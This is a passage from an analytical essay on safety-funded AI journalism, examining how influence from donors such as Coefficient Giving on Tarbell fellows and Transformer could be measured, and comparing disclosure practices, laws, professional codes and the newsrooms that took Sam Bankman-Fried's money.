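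### Indirect ties

Amuse on X found an indirect tie in the Huang coverage, where two fellows quoted the same analyst, Ryan Fedasiuk, whose institute shares donors with Tarbell. To count such ties, a researcher would need the name and employer of everyone quoted in each story, and dated grant records for those employers.

The raw count of stories quoting Coefficient Giving's grantees would look alarming even if reporters chose experts at random. According to the newsletter, the foundation has given $34.2 million to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and $21.5 million to the Institute for Progress. Suppose that 40 percent of the AI policy experts a reporter might call work somewhere it supports. A reporter who picked three at random would have a 78 percent chance of quoting at least one of them (1 − 0.6³). The useful measure is therefore the difference in how often funded and unfunded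 reporters quote grantees when covering the same events. If both groups do so in 78 percent of their stories, the fellows' rate is no evidence that Tarbell influences whom they quote. It would still show how much of the field one foundation supports, which may be the bigger issue.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a tie. A small grant to another department of an expert's university is a much weaker tie than a grant that pays most of her institute's costs. Many of these experts probably held their views before the grant, and a donor may have funded them because of those views.

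### Citations in official documents

Newsrooms that depend on donations already track when officials cite their work, as evidence of impact. The Center for Investigative Reporting's *Fall 2025 Impact Report* records that Representative Rosa DeLauro cited the center's reporter Julianne McShane at a House hearing in May 2025, while questioning the labor secretary about cancelled grants. The Labor Department quietly reposted the grants in July.

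For AI, researchers could search hearing transcripts, committee reports, regulators' consultations and parliamentary debates for the titles of funded stories and their authors' names. Searching only for the outlet's name would also pick up citations of its other stories. A citation is good evidence that somebody in the office saw the story, but DeLauro could have opposed the cuts before reading McShane, and the department may have reposted the grants for other reasons. Legislators often cite articles to attack them or to support decisions they have already made. An aide may also take an idea from a newsletter without mentioning the source, so counting citations could overstate or understate the outlets' influence.

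### How funders judge the media they pay for

Some donors rely on personal judgement. Marcus Abramovitch spoke to Crosson for about an hour and a half before giving Tarbell $7,500. Larger foundations often count outputs. Ford Foundation's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* describes a $525,000 grant whose main target is to train 1,000 journalists. The grant's aim is "refocusing policymaking discourse on real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios," so Ford wants to draw policymakers' attention in almost the opposite direction from the AI safety movement.

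Abramovitch wanted something more rigorous. In September 2025 Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to do for AI safety media what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. Austin Chen works at Manifund, which has funded several such videos and was thinking of funding more, so he had a stake in the answer. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

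views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

Dividing the minutes by the cost gives minutes per dollar. Audience quality is 1 for the average person in the world and could reach a billion if the only viewer were the American president. Fidelity is how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear.

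Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. By the same method, a Super Bowl advertisement would produce about 24, excluding production costs. Videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts or very short clips, and so did channels that earned money from their audience. Rational Animations ranked low despite its large audience because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined.

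Creators disputed the data in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. Michael Trazzi, who posts clips on TikTok, said the analysis had undercounted his viewing time tenfold. His count gave about 160 unadjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18, using Abramovitch's own estimate of Trazzi's costs. Miles said the figures made him look at least 12 times less cost-effective than he was, because they overstated his funding and left out his most-watched videos. Some of that gap came from counting creators' unpaid time as a cost, which seems reasonable. Another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's clips had six times as many as the next channel. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a clip that lasts a minute or less.

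The commenters also raised the problem that creators can count their views but can't tell how many come from people who also watch other channels on AI risk. This overlap matters because a viewer's hundredth minute on the subject probably matters less than the first.

The more serious objection for policy is that viewing time measures an input rather than a result. One commenter compared it to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. A Siliconversations video with about 80,000 views led viewers to send more than 2,000 emails to their representatives, and Trazzi said that a collaboration with the much larger channel Rational Animations had produced far fewer. Viewer minutes would not capture that difference. Email counts don't measure influence on policy either, because an office can receive the emails without acting on them.

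The audience weight makes the method almost useless for a newsletter written for officials. At 200 adjusted minutes per dollar, one minute of the president's time would be worth $5 million, so *Transformer* would look like a good or bad use of money depending on who the evaluator guessed had opened it.

The alignment weight makes sense for a campaign video, but a donor who used it to score journalism would pay reporters more for agreeing with the donor, and a well-reported story in favour of faster AI development could get a negative score. Abramovitch planned to extend the method to articles. There is no sign that Coefficient Giving judges Tarbell this way, and if it did, critics would have much better evidence than they have now. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* already cites about 120 viewer minutes per dollar as a reason to pay twenty people to make videos for three months.

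The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public concern, has come closer to measuring persuasion, though not among policymakers. Its founder wrote in the same comments that the group had surveyed people after they saw its media work, and that 22 percent on average had lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. He estimated that it had changed 1.8 million minds in total, but he based this on circulation figures that he admitted were probably too high.

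### A study that could be done

A better study would combine a record of the coverage with an experiment on legislators' staff. It would start by listing every safety-funded story with its date, outlet, author, subject, funder and quoted experts. Roush notes that Tarbell's website lists earlier stories its grants paid for, and fellows' articles are in their hosts' archives. The researchers would match each story with an unfunded one from a similar outlet for a blind comparison, and put stories by Pulitzer Center fellows in a separate group.

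The researchers would also recruit a panel of legislative staff and ask them every few months what they read, which issues they think are urgent, what they know about AI and what they have done about it. A random third of the panel would get *Transformer* straight away, another third would get an AI newsletter of similar length with no safety funding, and the rest would get nothing until the study ended. The researchers would need the second group to distinguish the effect of safety-funded coverage from the effect of reading about AI at all.

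The numbers below are illustrative and keep the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of detection.

| What the researchers compare | Difference they want to detect | Staff needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| How urgent staff think AI is, before and after | 0.4 points on a 10-point scale | 200 |
| Share who take a step on AI, such as drafting a hearing question | 20% against 30% | 290 |
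| Share who take a step on AI | 20% against 25% | 1,090 |

The urgency figure is based on the assumptions that answers typically vary by about 2 points and that each person's two answers are fairly similar (a correlation of 0.7). To end with 290 people in each of three groups after a quarter drop out, the study would have to recruit about 1,160. It should take only one person from each office, because colleagues forward newsletters to each other. Congress has only 535 members, so even if every office joined, the study would have less than half the people it needs.

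State legislatures could supply the rest of the participants, if their staff agreed to take part. But very few state legislators answered the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, and taking part in a panel is much more work than answering a single survey. A simpler version would email the newsletter to randomly chosen state offices and record who clicked or asked for a briefing, much as Schiff and Schiff did. This would not require a panel, but it could not detect changes in belief.

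Tarbell's host newsrooms could also test the effect of publication by letting researchers randomise the week in which a finished feature runs, as King and colleagues did. This works only for stories that can wait, and there have been few weeks without major AI news since the summer of 2026.

The four views predict different results, though more than one could be true. If donors are filling a gap, funded stories should contain more facts that nobody else had published, and staff who get *Transformer* should know more without moving towards the policies donors favour. The charge that donors are buying influence would gain support if funded stories about the same events were more critical of Anthropic's rivals than of Anthropic, and if *Transformer*'s readers moved towards stricter AI rules while readers of the other newsletter did not. If the main effect is selection, matched stories should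 be similar, but the register would contain more about frontier companies and less about subjects such as welfare software, and readers' priorities would shift the same way.

If industry money and events matter more, few staff should read the outlets, and the three groups should differ little and react together when something like the Hugging Face breach happens. Finding no difference would only weakly support this view unless the study was large. With 290 people in each group, the margin of error on the share taking action would be six or seven percentage points either way.

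To estimate the combined effect, the researchers would first multiply each outlet's effect on a reader by its number of readers. If 5 percent of Congress's 12,000 aides read *Transformer*, and it makes 5 percent more of them act, about 30 more aides would act. The estimates for different outlets could not simply be added together, because their audiences overlap and a second newsletter may have less effect than the first.

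Some of the obstacles are ethical. Staff would have to agree to take part and know that the study was about AI news, but they couldn't be told which donors funded which newsletter until the end, because knowing would spoil the comparison. Their answers would need strong protection, since a record of what a senator's aide reads and privately thinks would be valuable to lobbyists and embarrassing if it leaked. Editors should never hold back a story about an immediate danger to suit an experiment. Some people will object to any experiment that might change what a legislature does, even if it only delivers a newsletter that anyone can subscribe to.

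Funding is another difficulty, because few people would trust a study that Coefficient Giving or OpenAI paid for alone. The two sides could split the cost and publish their predictions before the data came in, but Tarbell would also have to open its records to researchers its critics had helped choose.

Even a well-run trial could miss the most important case, because it measures average effects on many people. A donor's money might matter only once, when a reporter shows one committee aide a document that changes a bill. Interviewing the staff who worked on a few AI bills, and checking their accounts against the successive drafts, would be more likely to reveal such a case.

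## What is disclosed, and what should be

Readers can allow for a donor's interests only if they know who the donor is. With safety-funded journalism they can usually find out, though often only by searching a website other than the one that published the story. It is harder to learn what share of an outlet's funding a donor supplies, or what the donor has invested in AI companies.

### What readers can find now

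Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000. According to Freedom Bunker, Tarbell's supporters page sorts donors into tiers, and the top tier covers lifetime gifts of $1 million or more. Coefficient Giving therefore appears in the same tier as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although by Manifund's count it has given about 11 times as much as Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer. The page shows who the big donors are, but not that Coefficient Giving supplies nearly 90% of the funding.

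Other organisations set different disclosure thresholds. The table below lists those of WFYI, a public broadcaster in Indiana (*Donor Transparency Policy*); The Dial, an international magazine (*Editorial Independence and Donor Transparency Policies*); American Journalism Project (*Our supporters*); and Poynter, a journalism school. The last column applies each threshold to the 11 Tarbell donors in Manifund's database.

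| Organisation | Gift at which it names the donor | Tarbell donors it would name |
|---|---|---|
| WFYI | $1,000 a year | 9 of 11 |
| The Dial | $5,000 a year | 8 of 11 |
| American Journalism Project | $5,000 since 2019 | 8 of 11 |
| Tarbell | More than $10,000 | 5 of 11 |
| Poynter | $50,000 | 4 of 11 |

Whether Tarbell names people who gave $7,500 hardly matters, because its four largest donors gave more than 99.8 percent of the money. Readers would learn far more if it published exact amounts.

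Transformer promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. Its call for Jensen Huang to resign as head of Nvidia did not break that rule, since Nvidia is not a funder. But Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic, which opposes Nvidia on chip exports. Freedom Bunker, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the stake he and his wife moved into a non-profit is now worth billions of dollars, after Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Transformer bans its staff from owning individual stocks in companies it covers. It is odd to hold reporters to that standard but leave readers to discover the main funder's connection themselves.

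The ethics page says it was last updated on September 8, 2025, but it uses the name Coefficient Giving, which the foundation adopted later that year. Somebody evidently corrected the name without changing the date. That edit was harmless, but if a promise on the page changed, readers would need to know which version applied on the day a story was published.

Tarbell asks its host newsrooms to disclose its support, which some do in the article and others in the reporter's biography. Freedom Bunker found that two November episodes of *Machine Gods* ended by crediting Tarbell, the Hewlett Foundation and Emerson Collective. Both episodes opened with advertisements for 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is also Tarbell's main donor. The credits did not mention the shared donor.

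NBC added its note only after OpenAI complained, and Tani writes that it did so "quietly". The note named the Future of Life Institute as a funder of Tarbell. A reader could easily have assumed the institute was Tarbell's main backer, though it had supplied less than 5 percent of Tarbell's funding. People who read the story on the first day would not have seen the note.

Critics say that some fellows' stories in *Time* and elsewhere carried no disclosure. Checking this requires archived copies from the day of publication, because the live page may have changed since, as in the NBC case. It also requires reading the author's biography, where a disclosure is easy to miss and may disappear when another site republishes the article.

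It is unclear how long a host newsroom should keep disclosing a fellowship after the funding ends. Understanding AI was very clear about the change, telling its paying subscribers on the day Kai Williams moved from Tarbell's support to its own payroll. NBC presumably now pays the former fellow who covered Huang for it, so there is no continuing payment to disclose, but Tarbell still chose and trained the reporter. Mentioning the fellowship in the reporter's biography for a year after it ends seems a reasonable compromise.

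### What the law requires

The law requires almost none of this disclosure. An American charity must tell the Internal Revenue Service who its large donors are, but it can remove their names from the public copy of its tax return. Private foundations must eventually publish the grants they make. A donor can avoid this by giving through a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity, because the public record then shows that charity as the source.

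Charities also list their grants to organisations in their returns, but these come out slowly. If Tarbell's financial year is the calendar year and it paid NPR in 2026, the $250,000 should appear in a return due in May 2027, or in November with the usual extension. By then the reporting will be a year old. Charities report grants to individuals only as totals, so a return would not identify the freelancers who received story grants. Commercial hosts such as CNBC do not file these returns.

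Congress or a state would find it hard to make news outlets publish their donors' names. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors. The Court found that the rule burdened freedom of association, even though California did not plan to publish the names. A law requiring news outlets to publish them would face the same objection, as well as one about press freedom.

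Lobbying law does not apply to the coverage either. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers people paid to contact officials on a client's behalf. It exempts contacts by news organisations that are gathering or publishing news, and anything said in a publication distributed to the public. *Transformer* can therefore interview a Senate aide and publish an editorial about a bill without registering, whereas a campaign group that paid someone to press the same aide about it might have to register. The exemption is sensible, since most newspapers publish editorials about legislation. Critics who call Tarbell a lobbying operation are arguing about its purpose, which is not a criterion under the Act.

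The Foreign Agents Registration Act is stricter about money. It covers people in the United States who do political or publicity work at the direction or request of a foreign government, company or person. American news organisations are exempt, but an outlet can lose the exemption if a foreign principal subsidises it. The company that produced American programmes for the Russian channel RT registered in 2017 under pressure from the Justice Department. Tallinn is Estonian, so an opponent of Tarbell could try to use the law against it. This would probably fail, because a donation does not make the recipient the donor's agent. The government would have to show that Tarbell acted at his direction or request, and there is no evidence that it did.

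The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement rules come closest to what critics want, but they concern products. Anyone a company pays to praise what it sells must disclose the payment, so a YouTuber paid by OpenAI to recommend ChatGPT would have to say so. The rules probably don't apply to a YouTuber who takes a grant from the Future of Life Institute to warn about AI, because that person isn't selling anything. They also may not apply to an influencer whom the industry pays to attack export controls. Online creators face the weakest rules and are also the hardest to trace.

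In the European Union, the European Media Freedom Act has required news providers since August 2025 to publish their owners' names and how much state advertising money they receive. It has no similar rule for private grants. The act also requires news providers to take measures to disclose conflicts of interest that could affect their coverage, which could include having a reporter paid by a donor, but it lets them choose the measures. An outlet in Brussels that hosts a donor-funded fellow could reasonably conclude that disclosing this on a page of its website is enough.

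### Professional codes

Journalists' own codes set much higher standards for disclosure, though often only for non-profits. The Institute for Nonprofit News sets standards on donors for its members, and The Dial follows them when it accepts anonymous gifts, which can go only to its general support, with safeguards to keep the spending independent. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the institute vets members for financial transparency. Its standards don't cover Bloomberg, CNBC or *USA Today*, which are commercial companies.

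The American Press Institute's *Guiding principles for nonprofit newsrooms* fits the Tarbell case more closely. It advises newsrooms to have a process for reviewing money for a single beat, especially if the funder has an interest in related policy. It also advises them to tell the public who funds specific projects and to work out in advance how they will explain a grant to critics, which would have given NBC a ready answer for OpenAI.

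The Society of Professional Journalists' code also covers commercial newsrooms. Under the code, journalists should avoid conflicts of interest and disclose those they cannot avoid, but the code is voluntary and nobody enforces it. In its ethics handbook, NPR promises to disclose any relationship with a funder that "might appear to influence our coverage." Under a strict reading, NPR's Power and Influence team would mention Tarbell in any story about AI safety donors, and perhaps in stories about Anthropic.

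These codes are aimed at newsrooms, although the donor often knows more about the conflict. Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders* describes a November 2026 toolkit for foundations, with a model policy and realistic scenarios for cases in which their board members, staff or donors have ties to organisations the funded newsroom covers. Coefficient Giving would be an obvious user. An editor at the *Los Angeles Times* cannot be expected to know who owns which shares in Anthropic, but the foundation could send every funded newsroom a short statement of such ties once a year.

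### What newsrooms did with Sam Bankman-Fried's money

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and had also put money into several newsrooms. A jury later convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers. The newsrooms' conduct is a useful test of disclosure because they decided what to disclose while his reputation was good.

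Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, promised ProPublica $5 million over three years for reporting on pandemic preparedness and biosecurity. ProPublica announced the grant publicly. It had received about a third of the money when FTX collapsed, and later said it would return that money. The foundation also promised *The Intercept* $4 million for similar coverage and paid $500,000 of it. *The Intercept* disclosed the grant in its reporting on Bankman-Fried's political activities, and losing the rest left it with a budget shortfall.

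A third grant went to Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, for a project planned for 2023, but Vox paused the project. Days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Future Perfect's Kelsey Piper published messages in which Bankman-Fried disparaged regulators and suggested that much of his talk about ethics had been for show. The article, which disclosed the grant, was one of the most damaging pieces about Bankman-Fried, who had funded the section but by then had no more money to give.

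Sam Bankman-Fried invested about $10 million in Semafor, which disclosed this in stories about him. In January 2023 Semafor announced that it would buy out his stake and keep the money in a separate account until the authorities said where it should go.

The worst case was *The Block*, a cryptocurrency news site. Axios revealed in December 2022 that the site's chief executive, Michael McCaffrey, had secretly borrowed about $43 million from Bankman-Fried's trading firm. McCaffrey used some of it to buy out the site's investors and some to buy property in the Bahamas. He resigned, and the company said that nobody else there had known, so its reporters had been covering FTX without realising who was financing their employer, and readers had good reason to doubt even the honest stories.

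Disclosure let the first four outlets quickly account for money that turned out to be tainted and keep reporting on the man who had given it. It did not prevent them from taking the money, and no donor list could have revealed the fraud.

Their notes had an important gap, because a note that named only Bankman-Fried's family foundation would not have told readers about his brother's lobbying. While the foundation was paying for journalism about pandemics, his brother ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied Congress to spend more on preventing them. Coefficient Giving similarly funds both AI reporting and groups that work on AI policy, so a note that names only Tarbell leaves out the policy funding, which is the fact most useful to a sceptical reader.

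A newsroom should also decide in advance when it would return a gift. In 2026, Tarbell gave back $28,650 because Manifund had hired a former associate of Bankman-Fried. That was about 0.1 percent of what Tarbell had received. Returning Coefficient Giving's money would be a far harder decision, and most of it would presumably have been spent already.

### Whether disclosure works

Many readers miss advertising labels. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 people an advertisement written to look like a news article and varied the wording and position of its label. Only about 7 percent recognised it as advertising. A second experiment tracked the eye movements of 60 people. Ninety percent looked at the label when it was in the middle of the page, 60 percent when it was at the bottom, and 40 percent when it was at the top.

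Those results raise doubts about current practice. The Examination, a non-profit newsroom, promises to disclose collaborations and any money behind them prominently, for example at the top of the story. Readers may have learned to skip text between the headline and the first paragraph, even though that seems the most honest place for a disclosure. Tarbell's usual disclosure comes at the end of an article, where Dossier claims that most readers scroll past it. Sixty people is a small sample, and a disguised advertisement differs from a reported story, so an editor should not redesign a website on this evidence. It would be sensible to test a disclosure in the body of the article, next to the first mention of the donor or its cause.

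When readers notice transparency features, the effect on trust seems small. Karlsson, Clerwall and Nord (2014) tested several features on more than a thousand Swedes and found almost no effect on how credible they thought the news was. Curry and Stroud (2019) found a modest benefit from combining several features on one page. The Trust Project also combines features, using eight indicators, and its partner newsrooms commit to disclosing their funding. Neither experiment tested a note about a donor with a political aim, and such a note might well reduce trust.

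Research on political advertising suggests that the name in the note matters. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) showed Americans an attack ad from an outside group with a bland name, and the ad did less damage to its target when viewers also learned who the group's donors were. "The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism" sounds similarly neutral to most readers. If the finding carries over, a note that named Coefficient Giving and described what it does would make readers more cautious than the present wording.

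Disclosure can also backfire. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Each student got a suggestion from an adviser who had looked at the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Advisers who earned more from high estimates suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. Students who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average estimate was about $18, compared with about $17 for students who didn't know.

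The researchers offered two explanations. Some advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the student to discount what they said. Others may have felt free to mislead someone who had received fair warning.

A Tarbell fellow is in a different position from those advisers. No one pays her more for a more alarming story, her editor can cut an exaggeration, and she will probably want a job at a newsroom that values accuracy. The finding seems to apply better to the people who accept the money. An editor who knows that a note will appear under every story may feel less need to ask whether the newsroom should take the grant. But when Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers turn down the conflict of interest in a later experiment, more did so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. This is a reason to make newsrooms publish the terms before a fellow starts work, while the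 editor can still say no.

### The options

Listing donors on an outlet's website is the easiest option, and most safety-funded bodies already do it. Tarbell could quickly improve its list by replacing the donor tiers with the amount, date and purpose of each donation. The Texas Tribune has published the exact amount from each corporate sponsor by year, whether it came in cash or in kind, and which foundations paid for which areas of coverage. Lists can also help an outlet's own reporters. Jessica Huseman of Votebeat, which covers elections, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters who see their outlet publish something out of character should be able to look up who has just sent a large cheque. But a list helps only people who already suspect something and go looking.

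Notes on individual stories reach more people and cost almost nothing. The Fuller Project, another non-profit newsroom, promises to disclose funding for an area of coverage alongside the articles. A more complete version of Tarbell's standard line might read "Tarbell pays this reporter's salary. Its main donor, Coefficient Giving, also funds groups that work on AI policy." In 18 words, this would give readers much more information than the present line. The note should appear in the text that other outlets republish, and any note added later should be dated.

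Notes on indirect ties would reveal the most about conflicts of interest, but could easily become absurd. The Atlantic Council received at least $1 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to the think tank's *2025 honor roll of contributors*. It also took money from Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and the American defence department. If a Tarbell fellow quoted one of its experts, a note that mentioned only the shared donor would make the expert seem beholden to the AI safety movement, while a note that mentioned every donor with an interest in AI would be longer than the quotation. And if 40 percent of the experts a reporter might call work somewhere Coefficient Giving supports, most stories would need a note and readers would stop noticing them.

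A narrower rule would be more practical. Outlets could disclose a shared donor if it supplies at least a tenth of the income of the expert's institute, or if the institute or a company the donor has invested in is a main subject of the story. Future Perfect already does something close to this in its coverage of Anthropic, where it has told readers that an early investor in the company runs a foundation that helps fund Future Perfect. *Transformer* could have put a similar sentence under its editorial about Huang. The one-tenth threshold is arbitrary, and think tanks that report donations in ranges, as the Atlantic Council does, would have to publish amounts before anyone could apply it.

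Casey Newton sets a good example in disclosing personal ties. Platformer's *Ethics policy* says that his partner works at Anthropic and that they got engaged in February 2026, and it explains how they divide their finances and which subjects they keep apart. He emails a link to the policy to every new subscriber and includes one in each edition. According to Freedom Bunker, he also mentioned his partner's job while interviewing an adviser to Anthropic in the November 18 episode of *Machine Gods*. Transformer discloses romantic and financial relationships but not friendships. Almost every newsroom does the same, though in a field as small as AI safety, some friendships may matter more than a modest grant.

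A machine-readable public register would be the most useful option for researchers and policymakers. Each entry would link a story to its reporter, host newsroom, intermediary and original donor, with the dates the funding began and ended. An aide could look up an article before using it in a briefing. A chatbot summarising the article could also mention the funding listed in the register, whereas it might well leave out a disclosure note at the bottom of the page.

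Entering the stories would take little time. If 24 fellows each published two stories a week for 39 weeks, Tarbell would have 1,872 stories to enter, which would take about 62 hours at two minutes each. Keeping a register accurate is harder. Harvard's Future of Media Project compiled one by hand in 2021, the *Index of Emerging Nonprofit Media and Donors*, but a list like that is soon out of date. Manifund's database is more current, but it still counts gifts that Tarbell has returned. Manifund also funds AI safety projects, so a university or a journalism association would be a more credible host. An official register would be a bad idea because a hostile government could use it to punish outlets it disliked.

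Equal rules for industry money would be the hardest to agree on. Some industry funding is easy to find. Lenfest Institute's *A front-row view of generative AI at news organizations* appears on a website with a banner that announces OpenAI's support for the institute's AI fellowships, and the American Journalism Project lists its corporate supporters alongside its foundations. The *Wall Street Journal* tells readers in stories about OpenAI that its owner has a licensing deal with the company. This is better disclosure than NBC's, although the note leaves out the deal's value.

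An equal rule would apply to anyone with an interest in AI policy who pays a newsroom, whether through a grant, licence, software credits or purchase. A threshold set as a share of revenue would not work. News Corp's OpenAI licence may be worth $50 million a year but is less than 1 percent of its revenue, so a 1 percent rule would exempt it while covering a small newsletter that took $5,000. A flat $10,000 threshold, which Tarbell already uses, would cover the licence and exempt the newsletter. Publishers would object that their contracts are confidential, but they could disclose a deal's existence and length now and include a right to publish its value in the next contract. Paid influencers would still avoid the rule, since few belong to any body that could impose it.

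### When disclosure becomes a weapon

The best argument against more disclosure is that companies will use it to dismiss reporting they can't refute, as Tarbell accused OpenAI of doing with the NBC story. Dossier opens its attack by quoting Tarbell's standard funding line, so a newsroom that left the line out would have given Dossier less material. In November 2022, Elon Musk responded to Semafor's reporting about him by saying that Bankman-Fried owned the outlet, though Bankman-Fried was only an investor.

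Expert readers also discount sound work because of who funded it. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, some rigorous and some weak, and varied who had supposedly paid for them. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, even when the trials were rigorous. A funding note gives readers reason to examine a story more closely, but many will stop reading instead. Journalists on small grants have the most to lose, because they lack the reputation of a well-known outlet.

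Hiding the money is still a bad answer, because it tends to come out when it does the most harm. The missing note strengthened OpenAI's complaint against NBC, and a competitor revealed *The Block*'s loans before *The Block* could explain them. Newsrooms can better limit the damage by putting the same note on every funded story, including those that praise an AI company, so that it doesn't look like an admission of bias in the critical ones. They can also state in the note who edited the story and whether the donor saw it before publication, which bears more directly on the story's reliability than the donor's name does.

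Uneven disclosure rules make the problem worse. If Tarbell's fellows disclose their funding and the influencers who attack them do not, readers will discount the fellows and take the influencers at face value. The industry rule is therefore worth pressing for at the same time, but Tarbell's hosts should not wait until everyone else agrees.
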